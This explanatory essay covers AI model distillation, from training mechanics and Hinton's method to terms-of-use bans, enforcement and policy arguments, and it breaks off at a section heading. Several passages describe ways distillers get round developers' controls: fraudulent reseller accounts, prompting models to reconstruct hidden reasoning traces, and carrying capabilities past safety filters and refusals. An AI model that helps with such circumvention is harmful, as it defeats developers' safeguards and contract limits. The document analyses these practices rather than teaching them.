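# Public knowledge, private AI models and the legal dispute over distillation

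## How a model learns from public text, and what distillation is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them. They build the models largely from writing that other people published, but their terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on the output. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. The dispute over it concerns both the law and who has a claim on knowledge that a great many people produced. Both questions depend a good deal on what goes into a model and what a customer can get out of it.

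### From public text to weights

Training begins with collecting text. Modern corpora often contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). One common source is Common Crawl, a non-profit's snapshot of billions of web pages. Developers remove menus and duplicate pages and give extra weight to sources they trust, such as Wikipedia and books. The Pile, a corpus that researchers assembled for its variety, also includes code from GitHub, medical papers and philosophy texts. Encyclopedia volunteers, scientists, novelists, programmers and people answering questions on forums wrote this material, and almost none of them had a language model in mind. Companies seldom publish the exact mixture of text they use to train commercial models.

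The model then goes through one exercise, over and over. The training software feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "water boils at 100 degrees", a good model puts most of its probability on "Celsius". The software checks the prediction against the token the author actually wrote and adjusts the numbers inside the model a little, so that this token gets a higher probability next time. Those numbers are the model's weights, and a model has anywhere from millions to over a trillion of them. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\Theta$ that make this sum as large as possible:

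$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, and the model predicts it from the $k$ tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. Predicting the next word of a medical paper requires some knowledge of medicine, and predicting the next line of a program requires some knowledge of programming, so the weights come to encode a good deal of both.

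This stage can take months for a large commercial model, and it produces a model that is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then finetune the model on examples of instructions with good answers, some written by people and some generated by stronger models. They also collect judgements about which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its scores as a reward. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and supply the reward directly. This later training depends less on public text than the first stage does and more on the developer, who chooses the examples and decides what counts as a good answer.

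The weights hold the result of training and stay fixed once it ends. They can't be searched like an archive, although van Duijn and colleagues note that models can reproduce exact snippets of the text they trained on. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may then download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell only outputs, through a chat application or an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers.

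### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Distillation predates chatbots and began as a way to save money. In 2015 the best results often came from training many models and averaging their predictions, which was too slow and expensive to offer to millions of users. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that one small model could learn most of what such a group had learned. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) generalised the method and gave it its name. Developers first train a large model, the teacher, then run it on a set of examples and record the probability it gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. They then train a small model, the student, to reproduce those probabilities. It helps to train the student on the correct answers as well, with less weight.

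The wrong answers matter a lot. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean use the example of a picture of a dog with four possible labels in *Dark knowledge*, the slides of a talk on the method. The first two rows below are theirs, and the third shows the teacher's row recalculated at a "temperature" of 5.

| | cow | dog | cat | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000000001 |
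| Teacher at temperature 5 | 0.037 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.009 |

Suppose two students each give "dog" a probability of 0.7. Student A gives "cat" 0.25, "cow" 0.04 and "car" 0.01, while Student B swaps the values for "cat" and "car". The usual penalty in training, cross-entropy, multiplies each target probability by the negative logarithm of the student's probability for the same label, then adds up the results. Both students score 0.36 when the only target is the correct answer, so training doesn't favor either one. When the targets are the teacher's probabilities, A scores 0.46 and B scores 0.78, and training lowers the probability B gives to "car".

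The second row still hides something. The teacher rates "cow" a thousand times likelier than "car", but both numbers are so close to zero that they barely touch the penalty. Temperature fixes this. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores $z_i$, and the method divides those scores by a number $T$ first:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A $T$ of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. A higher $T$ flattens it, and in the third row the cow's probability has risen enough for a student to learn that dogs resemble cows more than cars.

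Distillation had a large effect in experiments. On images of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained to match a larger network, which made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After a single correction to its overall tendency to answer "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about them from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, which show, for instance, that a particular 2 looks rather like a 3. In a speech-recognition test, a model trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy with correct answers alone and 57.0% with the teacher's probabilities, compared with 58.9% for training on the full data set.

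### What distillation means now, and what a customer can get

When the teacher is a language model, the same method applies at every token, and the student tries to match the teacher's whole distribution over what comes next. The distiller needs to see that distribution. Someone who has only the teacher's text knows which token appeared and nothing about the alternatives. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, the target is then 1 for that token and 0 for every other, and distillation becomes ordinary finetuning on the teacher's answers. This is the method in the first row of the table, with the teacher's pick in place of the correct answer. Asking the teacher repeatedly recovers some of the missing information. A hundred sampled answers for the dog picture would give about ninety dogs and ten cats, but it would take something like a million to see one cow.

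Most of what people now call distillation is this weaker kind, in which developers collect outputs from a stronger model, usually through its API, and train their own model on them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for it.

A richer form of distillation trains the student on reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that many recent models write before their final answer. The student then learns how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. According to Lambert in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, distillation today helps mostly in this form, early in finetuning, by getting a model to start reasoning at all. He thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens.

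The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and the score becomes the student's reward. In a more detailed version, the teacher gives its own probability for each token the student wrote, so the student gets feedback on each token instead of one score for the whole attempt. NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers in this way for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, according to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

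A paying customer of a closed model can get finished answers in bulk, including grades, since a grade is just another answer. The customer can't get the teacher's full probabilities. For some models, OpenAI's interface can list the probabilities of up to the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but a request to a reasoning model can return an error. A user quotes the message, that such probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Without the full probabilities, the customer can't use the 2015 method in its original form or the token-by-token grading.

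Commentators disagree about whether distillers obtain the reasoning traces that AI companies hide. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of these traces, citing safety in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Google's Gemini used to show them and then stopped, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation. A customer can still ask a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories, reports that one of them, DeepSeek, did this. The result is a reconstruction that may not match the original trace. Lambert writes that distillers also obtain the real traces, by getting around the way the API is meant to work. Sokhansanj (2026), in the policy commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, sees no evidence that anyone is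 obtaining full non-public reasoning chains. The disagreement also matters in law, because a hidden trace is much easier to describe as a secret than an answer on a customer's screen.

None of these limits apply to an open-weight model. Whoever runs the weights can read off every probability and every reasoning step.

### Copying weights, and distilling one's own model

Distillation differs from stealing a model, though the two are easily confused. A thief who copies the weights has the developer's exact model, but needs to break into the developer's systems or get help from inside. A distiller needs only an account to get access. Tishler, a litigator, points out in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026) that nobody has to breach a server because API access is enough. The distiller also needs a model to train, computing power and considerable skill. The resulting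 model has different weights, and it may behave like the original on the kinds of questions the distiller asked but quite differently on others.

Distillation therefore transfers no model file. Whether it transfers the model's knowledge depends on how that knowledge is defined. Hinton and colleagues thought that identifying knowledge with the weights had held the field back, and proposed treating it as the mapping from inputs to outputs that the weights implement. On that view, a student can acquire a teacher's knowledge without access to its weights. This is why developers can describe distillation as taking their capabilities, while Sokhansanj can say, also correctly, that the model remains a black box to the distiller.

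Developers do not object to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A developer that does this can use all of the larger model's probabilities and traces, and needs no one else's permission. The smaller model may even perform better. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was its flagship, ahead of the larger Opus, in large part because the company had distilled it well from versions of Opus. A rival that distils the same model can use only what a customer sees, and usually breaks the terms it agreed to. This is also common. Asked in court in 2026 whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Elon Musk answered "Partly". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that he thinks it very likely that most startups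 and research groups with fewer resources have distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree.

### The legal terms and the parties

The parties argue mostly from legal categories much older than language models, and mostly in US law.

Copyright gives the author of an original work control over copying it for a limited time. It protects the wording of a text or the code of a program, but anyone can use the facts and ideas in them. In the United States the author must be human, so copyright is hard to apply to text that a model writes.

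A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Weights on a guarded server easily fit that definition, as Tishler says, but answers sent to any subscriber fit it much less well. The law also allows reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a fairly obtained product.

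Developers ban the training of rival models in their terms of use, the contract that a service asks its users to accept. Courts enforce a contract only between those who made it, so the terms do not bind a stranger who finds a model's answers posted on the web, whereas copyright binds everyone. Copyright is federal law, and contract law is mostly state law. Under the rule of pre-emption, federal law displaces state law in its field, so a court may throw out a contract claim that in effect recreates copyright by private agreement.

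The parties dispute whether a company that learned from what the public wrote may stop others from learning from what its model writes, and if so by which of these means. The developers say yes, and complain that distillation lets rivals get, in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, what the developers had to pay for. The US government has largely taken their side where China is concerned. NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in an advisory about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by companies based there. The distillers range from those companies to xAI and university laboratories on small budgets. Defenders of public knowledge and open competition, Sokhansanj among them, answer that the leading models were themselves trained on "the commons of human knowledge", and that letting their owners learn from everyone while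 barring others from doing the same would concentrate power in a few firms. Some of the people who wrote the original text are suing the developers, but these writers have no obvious reason to side with the distillers either, since a distilled student model also uses their work indirectly.

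## What the terms of use forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models to build rivals, but a use that breaks one company's terms may be allowed under another's. Each company also has several sets of terms, usually one for chat application users and another for businesses that use the API.

### The wording of the clauses

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on January 1, 2026, and govern ChatGPT and its other services for individuals. Business customers accept a separate agreement, and OpenAI has updated it since the version used here. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have applied to the Claude chat application since October 8, 2025, and its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover the API. The commercial terms date from June 17, 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents.

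Google has general terms for all its products and additional terms for the Gemini API. The current API terms, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), took effect on March 23, 2026. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists developing competing models among the uses they prohibit. The API wording in the table comes from a 2024 version of Google's additional terms.

| Terms | Operative words | Do they cover a model that doesn't compete? |
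|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | use output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | No |
| OpenAI, business | "models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | No |
| Anthropic, commercial | "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | No |
| Anthropic, consumer | "train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" | Unclear |
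| Google, general | use AI-generated content "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology" | Yes |
| Google, Gemini API (2024) | "develop models that compete with the Services" | No |

OpenAI's terms restrict only the development of competing models, but they cover more than training on outputs. Read literally, they forbid an engineer at a rival laboratory from using ChatGPT to fix a bug in a training script, even if no model is trained on its answers. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid building any competing product, including one that involves no training, such as a coding assistant that a customer builds with Claude's help and runs on another company's model.

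Anthropic's consumer clause is harder to interpret. It forbids developing anything that competes with Anthropic's services, "including" the training of any AI model. This could ban all model training or only training that competes with Anthropic. Google's general terms are clear on this point. A biology student who trains a small classifier on text from the Gemini app breaks them, even if the classifier has no commercial value.

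Neither OpenAI's consumer terms nor Anthropic's commercial terms define competition, and both companies keep entering new markets. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare the same month. A company that used Claude to build a medical assistant in 2025 may have had no reason to think of Anthropic as a competitor until that announcement.

The consumer terms also restrict how people collect outputs. OpenAI forbids users from extracting output automatically, and Anthropic forbids them from harvesting data or using bots without an API key. Someone who scripts the chat application to gather fifty thousand answers breaks the terms regardless of how they use the answers. API customers pay for automated access, so the ban on competing matters much more to them.

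### Owning an output without being free to use it

The documents that contain the ban also give the output to the user. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that they own it and assigns them all its "right, title, and interest, if any". Anthropic does the same for its commercial customers.

The two clauses are compatible because one deals with property and the other is a promise, though critics find the combination odd. Someone can own a house after promising the previous owner never to open a shop in it. The phrase "if any" is strange, however. The US Copyright Office's position is that most AI output falls into the public domain. If that is right, the assignment may transfer nothing, leaving the promise as the only clause with any effect.

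Anthropic assigns its rights in the output to users only if they comply with its terms, a condition that OpenAI's assignment does not include. A customer who distils Claude in breach of those terms arguably never receives the rights, and Anthropic could claim that it still holds whatever rights exist.

Anthropic promises not to train on its commercial customers' inputs and outputs, and classes both as the customer's confidential information. But both OpenAI and Anthropic may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. A ChatGPT user who doesn't opt out lets OpenAI train on their conversations, while promising not to use those same conversations to train a rival model.

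*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, by the law professors Newman and Sawicki (2026), measures how common such ownership clauses are in the terms of 86 products. The sample combines a venture-capital firm's list of the fifty most visited generative AI sites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow. It leaves out products that didn't fit, including several business products sold mainly on private contracts. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two of them coded each set by hand before the professors checked the results.

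In 66.3% of the terms, the user owns any copyright in the output, and 24.4% don't address the matter. The provider takes a licence to use the output in 62.8%, and about a third of those licences cover any business purpose. These figures don't include the share of providers that forbid competing models.

### Four users

A shoe retailer that wants a support chatbot can buy API access, connect the model to its website and let customers ask about returns. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their APIs for this kind of use. The retailer runs into difficulty if it saves a year of good answers and trains a small model on them to cut its bill. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of its business agreement, allowed two kinds of training on output. A customer could build models that classify or organise data, as long as it did not distribute or sell them, and could fine-tune models that OpenAI supplied.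 A chatbot writes text, so only fine-tuning clearly fits. The retailer could use a large OpenAI model's answers to fine-tune a cheaper OpenAI model, but it would still be paying OpenAI. It could also argue that a shoe shop's private chatbot competes with nobody, though OpenAI could dispute that. OpenAI's later agreement still allows for a "Permitted Exception".

Anthropic interprets its ban in a help article, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* Customers may train tools for sentiment analysis, summarising, search and similar tasks, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The retailer's chatbot falls somewhere between the permitted and forbidden uses.

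Suppliers' terms differ on whether a start-up may use a large model's labels to fine-tune a small model that sorts insurance claims. Anthropic allows it, because its list of permitted uses includes content categorisation. OpenAI's older terms allowed the start-up to use the model in-house but not to sell it, though most start-ups would build such a model to sell. Google's general terms forbid it, but its API terms, at least as worded in 2024, forbid it only if the model competes with Google's services. A start-up that sells a general assistant trained on any of these companies' outputs breaks that company's terms.

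Even Anthropic's answer is less clear than it looks. In the same article, Anthropic tells customers that they need written permission to train or develop any AI model, and it forbids "using Outputs as training targets". But a summariser trained on Claude's summaries uses them as training targets, as does a classifier trained on Claude's labels. Anthropic can consistently permit these uses only if both statements apply just to models that compete with Claude. It doesn't say that they do, so a careful start-up would ask for written permission.

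A university researcher who sends a model ten thousand questions and publishes an analysis of the answers trains nothing, so the ban on competing doesn't apply, although the researcher will need an API account to collect the answers automatically. Google's general terms forbid training a small model on those answers, for example to study how distillation works. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid it only if a model that nobody sells can count as competing. OpenAI's consumer terms and Anthropic's commercial terms make no exception for academic work, and OpenAI's *Education Terms*, which cover teachers at schools and universities, include the same ban on competing.

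Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in place in November 2025. They started with the clauses in Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, and added any that appeared only in the other companies' terms. They sorted the clauses into fifteen categories, such as weapons, fraud and child safety. Anthropic's terms covered all fifteen, OpenAI's thirteen, Google's ten, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. These counts partly reflect the method, since the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. None of the categories is about competing models, so the comparison can't show which companies forbid distillation.

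The problems the study found for researchers mostly concern subject matter. OpenAI wants to review any use for national security or intelligence, and the study found no direct way to request a review. Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions, a task many social scientists want to do. The study proposes a standard research addendum, modelled on academic software licences, that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Distillation experiments would be an obvious candidate. The study did not include interviews with researchers, so it shows where the terms are unclear but not how much research they have stopped.

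The last case is a person who posts conversations with a chatbot online. The bans on competing don't stop anyone from publishing a chat, and they don't bind a laboratory that later scrapes the page. In *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, the developer Eric Hartford argues that because OpenAI gives users the output, they can publish it under a permissive licence such as MIT. He argues that others can then use it even to train competing models, because OpenAI's restrictions don't transfer with the data.

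That seems right about the reader of the page, but the person who posts is in a weaker position, at least with Claude. Anthropic forbids commercial customers to support a third party's attempt to build a competitor, and forbids consumers to help with one. Sharing a funny exchange is safe under any sensible reading of these terms, but generating a million answers and uploading them as a training set for open chatbots is much closer to what Anthropic prohibits, even if somebody else does the training.

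### Who can change the terms, and where disputes go

All of these answers can change while a project is under way. Newman and Sawicki found that 96.5% of the 86 sets of terms in their sample let one party change them without the other's agreement, and 88.4% expressly give that power to the provider alone. In 47 of the 86, the provider doesn't have to give any meaningful notice, and some providers only change the date at the top of the page.

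The large developers are better than that. OpenAI promises consumers thirty days' notice of changes that materially harm them. Anthropic gives commercial customers thirty days' notice in most cases and does not apply changes retroactively. A customer who objects can leave, but that may be expensive for a start-up that has built its product on one API, and thirty days is not long to decide.

Providers usually also choose where disputes are heard. In Newman and Sawicki's sample, 81.4% of the terms name a location, most often northern California, where many of the companies are based. OpenAI names San Francisco for claims that go to court. According to Davidson and colleagues, xAI sends disputes to Texas and DeepSeek sends them to Hangzhou. A small distiller in another country who thinks a ban is invalid would have to challenge it in the developer's home jurisdiction.

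### Enforcement

The quickest way to enforce the ban is to cut off the customer's access. OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke the terms, and the user can appeal to its support team. Anthropic may suspend a commercial customer whom it reasonably believes to be building a competitor. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Neither company has to prove its case in court first. Anthropic also limits its service to a list of supported countries and regions, so a company outside them breaks the terms just by signing up. There is little public record of suspensions because the developer normally tells only the customer.

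A developer can also ask a court for an injunction, which here would be an order to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to arbitration, a private substitute for court, but both keep the right to seek an injunction. This right matters more for Anthropic, because its commercial terms limit what either side owes the other to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits. If a laboratory spent $200,000 on Claude in a year and used the answers to train a rival that took millions in sales, Anthropic could recover at most $200,000 in damages as the contract is written.

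OpenAI's older business terms protected it better. They allowed claims for lost profits when a customer broke the restrictions on use, and lifted the twelve-month cap on liability for wilful misconduct, which would probably include most deliberate distillation. In their consumer terms, OpenAI and Anthropic limit only their own liability, not the user's, so on paper a person with a monthly subscription risks more by distilling Claude than a company with an API contract does.

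*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, found no developer that had sued to enforce these restrictions, either for damages or for an injunction. Whether a court would uphold them is a separate question. As evidence that developers don't enforce the bans, the lack of lawsuits is weaker than it seems. A claim for damages, including any brought since the paper, would normally go to arbitration, and neither an arbitration nor a settlement need appear in court records. In 2026, Anthropic used a public post to accuse three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude.

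Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, failing to enforce a right does not waive it, so a company that has ignored many small distillers can still act against the next one.

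## The developers' case for barring distillation

The terms of use forbid much more than the developers complain about in public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation, usually through fraud. A programmer who pays for Claude under their own name and trains a small general chatbot on its answers breaks Anthropic's terms but falls well outside that definition.

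The developers' allies accept the technique too. CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the government to act against Chinese distillers, lists uses it considers legitimate in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026): Black Forest Labs made smaller open-weight versions of its best image generator, OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026), a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, argues that nobody could enforce a general ban on distillation, and that a ban would protect two or three companies to everyone else's detriment.

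To justify stopping rivals in particular, the developers appeal to what the models cost, their own part in making them, the customer's consent, and safety.

### Free-riding

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Frontier models are the most capable ones of the day. The reasoning is much like the usual case for patents:

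1. Building a frontier model costs a great deal, and the developer spends most of it before the first sale.
2. A rival that trains on the model's outputs gets much of the same ability for far less.
3. With less to recover, the rival can undercut the developer or give its own model away.
4. If this becomes routine, investors can't expect their money back and will put in less.

The conclusion is that someone has to stop the copying, or there will be fewer frontier models for anyone to use, distillers included.

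If a training run costs $1 billion and the developer expects to sell 100 million monthly subscriptions over the model's life, each subscription has to bring in $10 on top of the cost of running the model. A rival who gets a similar model for $50 million and sells as many subscriptions needs only 50 cents from each. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that laboratories that distill a model and then release the weights turn the developer's spending into a subsidy for the whole world market.

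The developers' allies most often quote a figure of $18 billion. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), takes it from the research group Epoch AI, whose data suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic together have spent more than that on computing for research and development since 2024. The industry's total spending is certainly larger, because the figure covers only two companies and leaves out salaries and data. But it isn't the cost of any particular model, since it includes computing for experiments and abandoned ideas. CNAS puts the cost of a single large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites an Epoch AI projection of more than $1 billion by 2027.

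Company-wide figures are larger but harder to use, because they include the cost of running models for customers as well as training them, and a distiller also has to pay running costs once it has customers of its own. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts that the newsletter capefearadvisors summarises in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of future spending on computing, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-sale documents.

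The cost of copying is much less clear. Anthropic says "a fraction of the cost" without naming the fraction. Just Security cites the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training its R1 model. The figure DeepSeek published covers only the final training run of the model R1 was built on, not earlier research and experiments, so comparing it with $18 billion sets one run against years of work at two companies. Some of the saving also came from DeepSeek's own work. Fedasiuk, who wants the government to punish Chinese laboratories for fraud, credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning.

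The obvious objection is that investors are still funding frontier models. OpenAI began discussing distillation with US officials soon after R1 appeared in January 2025. According to Mowshowitz, by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Investors evidently don't yet believe that distillation makes frontier models a bad investment.

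The developers can answer that investors are counting on the bans to hold, and that distillation harms developers by shortening their lead. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the US lead over Chinese models at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. If that is right, distillation has halved the time in which a developer can charge extra for having the best model. But Chhabra's employer has a stake in the dispute, and nobody observed what the lead would have been without distillation. Even the developers' allies are unsure how much distillation contributes. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, want sanctions on the distillers but concede that another model's outputs can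 interact unpredictably with a student model's existing training and don't always improve the student.

### What the developer adds

Developers can argue that training a model on Wikipedia takes nothing from the public, since Wikipedia remains available to everyone. Any developer can start from much the same public text, yet the resulting models differ enormously, so the difference must come from what each developer did with the text. Customers pay for that difference, and a distiller takes it. A rival who wants only the public knowledge can get it from the original sources.

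CNAS supports the developers' case by describing the later stage of training, after the model has learned from public text. Some of the model's attempts at hard problems are difficult to grade. For example, judging whether it has translated a whole codebase into another programming language with every connected feature intact takes a very capable grader. US developers also buy expert-written data and practice environments from specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mechanize. According to CNAS, distillers can target reasoning and software skills that "cannot be replicated from public data".

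This is a good argument that developers add something, but a weaker one for letting them control the result, because CNAS also says that the stages reinforce each other, since a model better grounded in public text gains more from later training. When Claude explains how a heart drug works, the contribution of the medical literature can't be separated from that of Anthropic's engineers, and the ban covers the whole answer. Sokhansanj similarly warns in a commentary on LawAI's website that property rights in outputs would give AI companies control over "text they did not write".

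The developers' best reply is that distillation is the only use they forbid. Customers may still quote an answer, sell it or act on it. People also routinely charge for arranging what others discovered, as textbook writers do. But a textbook's copyright doesn't stop a reader from learning the subject and writing a competing textbook, which is roughly what the developers want to prevent. Public text is also no longer quite open to everyone, since many sites now block crawlers or charge for access that used to be free.

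Wildeford and Bearman compare the distiller to a restaurant owner who visits a Michelin-starred rival hundreds of times, orders the same dish each time and works out the recipe. They mean to show how copying skips the work. Yet most people would think the owner was free to do this unless the owner had promised not to or had got in under a false name.

### Consent

Developers can argue that a customer who accepts their conditions and then builds a rival model has broken a promise. On this argument, nobody has a right to use Claude, so Anthropic may sell access on conditions. Anyone who dislikes the conditions can buy from another company or train a model on public text.

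The usual complaint about terms of use, that nobody reads them, is weak when the distiller is a large laboratory. IAPS thinks the companies that the developers accused in February 2026 presumably knew they were breaking the terms. Many distillers never honestly agreed to the terms. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it reports that laboratories there go through resellers who open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argues in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that "the key distinction is authorization."

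Fraud makes the accusation much stronger, but it also shifts the argument from distillation to the fraud itself. Fedasiuk would punish companies that build networks of fake accounts, but would treat training on the open internet or on deliberately open models as fair competition. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy institute, takes a similar position. Its writer Maldonado argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that federal sanctions shouldn't depend on terms of use, which are private contracts that forbid plenty of harmless conduct. This reasoning is grounds for condemning the use of a stolen credit card to get Claude's answers, whatever the thief does with them, but not for stopping a customer who signs up honestly and pays.

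For that customer, the argument depends on being able to buy elsewhere, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid building competing models. The developers can point to open-weight models, which are now close behind. SCSP gives the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 a score of 158 on an Epoch AI index that combines more than fifty benchmarks, against 163 for Claude Fable 5. But if the accusations are correct, these models are so good partly because of distillation, and an effective ban would weaken the alternative that makes the ban seem fair. Fedasiuk's proposal that the US government help pay for American open-weight models would ease this problem, but it would take years and a lot of public money.

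The argument from consent also doesn't cover laboratories that buy outputs secondhand. Anthropic reports that some laboratories buy transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, who often saved them without telling the users. Anthropic can fairly say that the reseller broke Anthropic's terms to get the transcripts and that the buyer probably guessed this. That is a serious complaint about the purchase, but the buyer hasn't broken a promise to Anthropic.

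### Safety and security

Developers also argue that stopping unauthorised distillation keeps dangerous abilities behind safeguards. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's promise. A frontier model can help with dangerous work, such as designing a biological weapon, so its developer trains it to refuse and runs filters around it. If a distiller trains a model on a million good answers to programming questions, that model gets better at programming from data that contains no refusals, and the filters remain on the developer's servers. If the distiller then releases the weights, anyone can use the new abilities without the safeguards.

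Anthropic reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people acquire dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the collected exchanges are mostly about other subjects, such as programming, because better general reasoning carries over to most tasks. Safeguards on the frontier model can still limit what a distiller gets. According to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratory Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and moved to models that its staff thought had weaker safeguards.

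Critics can reply that a distiller is free to add its own safeguards, and that finetuning can remove safeguards from any open-weight model, distilled or not. The danger would then come from releasing the weights of strong models, which a laboratory can do without copying anyone. Developers answer that those models would be less capable without distillation. This argument too depends on how much capability distillation transfers.

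Wildeford and Bearman describe a less obvious risk. Several developers decide whether a model is safe to release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with other models. Each capable Chinese model without good safeguards adds to what people can already do, so a US developer can then justify releasing a riskier model. This mechanism seems plausible, but the developers are partly responsible for it, since they chose the standard and could choose a stricter one.

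The last part of the case concerns the Chinese state. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to keep Chinese developers short of computing power. CNAS argues that distillation helps them get around the shortage, because American data centres generate their training data. The Chinese military may then use the resulting models. Just Security cites Jamestown Foundation research that found dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS reports that the army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on one such system. According to Wildeford and Bearman, Russian developers are adapting DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for use in Ukraine.

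This is good evidence that armies use Chinese models, though SCSP found only indirect state ties for two of the accused laboratories, MiniMax and Moonshot. The evidence doesn't show how much worse the systems would be without distillation. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai suspects that the American campaign is driven by unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Fedasiuk recognises the temptation to use security as a reason to limit competition. He thinks that protecting Anthropic and OpenAI from theft is a US national security interest, but that "protecting them from competition is not".

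Anthropic's terms of use forbid training a competing model on Claude's answers, whether or not that model is safe. A British start-up with excellent safeguards and no connection to any army breaks the terms if it does this, just as DeepSeek does. Anthropic could reply that it has no way to inspect every rival's safety work and that a flat ban is much easier to apply. It could also give a careful rival written permission.

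## The case for public knowledge and open competition

The British start-up could defend itself by arguing that Claude's knowledge came from the public, so Anthropic should not decide who may learn from it. It could instead argue that anyone may learn from a product they have honestly paid for, wherever its knowledge came from. Critics of the developers, such as Sokhansanj, tend to make both arguments together.

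The argument from origin and the argument from competition don't depend on each other. If Anthropic had paid its own staff to write every word that Claude learned from, the argument from origin would fail, but the argument from competition would be as strong as before. Or suppose a rival distils Claude, keeps its weights secret and forbids its own customers to distil. Defenders of competition can be content with that, since customers now have two suppliers, but people who care about origin would object that a second company now charges for access to what the public wrote.

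### From common land to common knowledge

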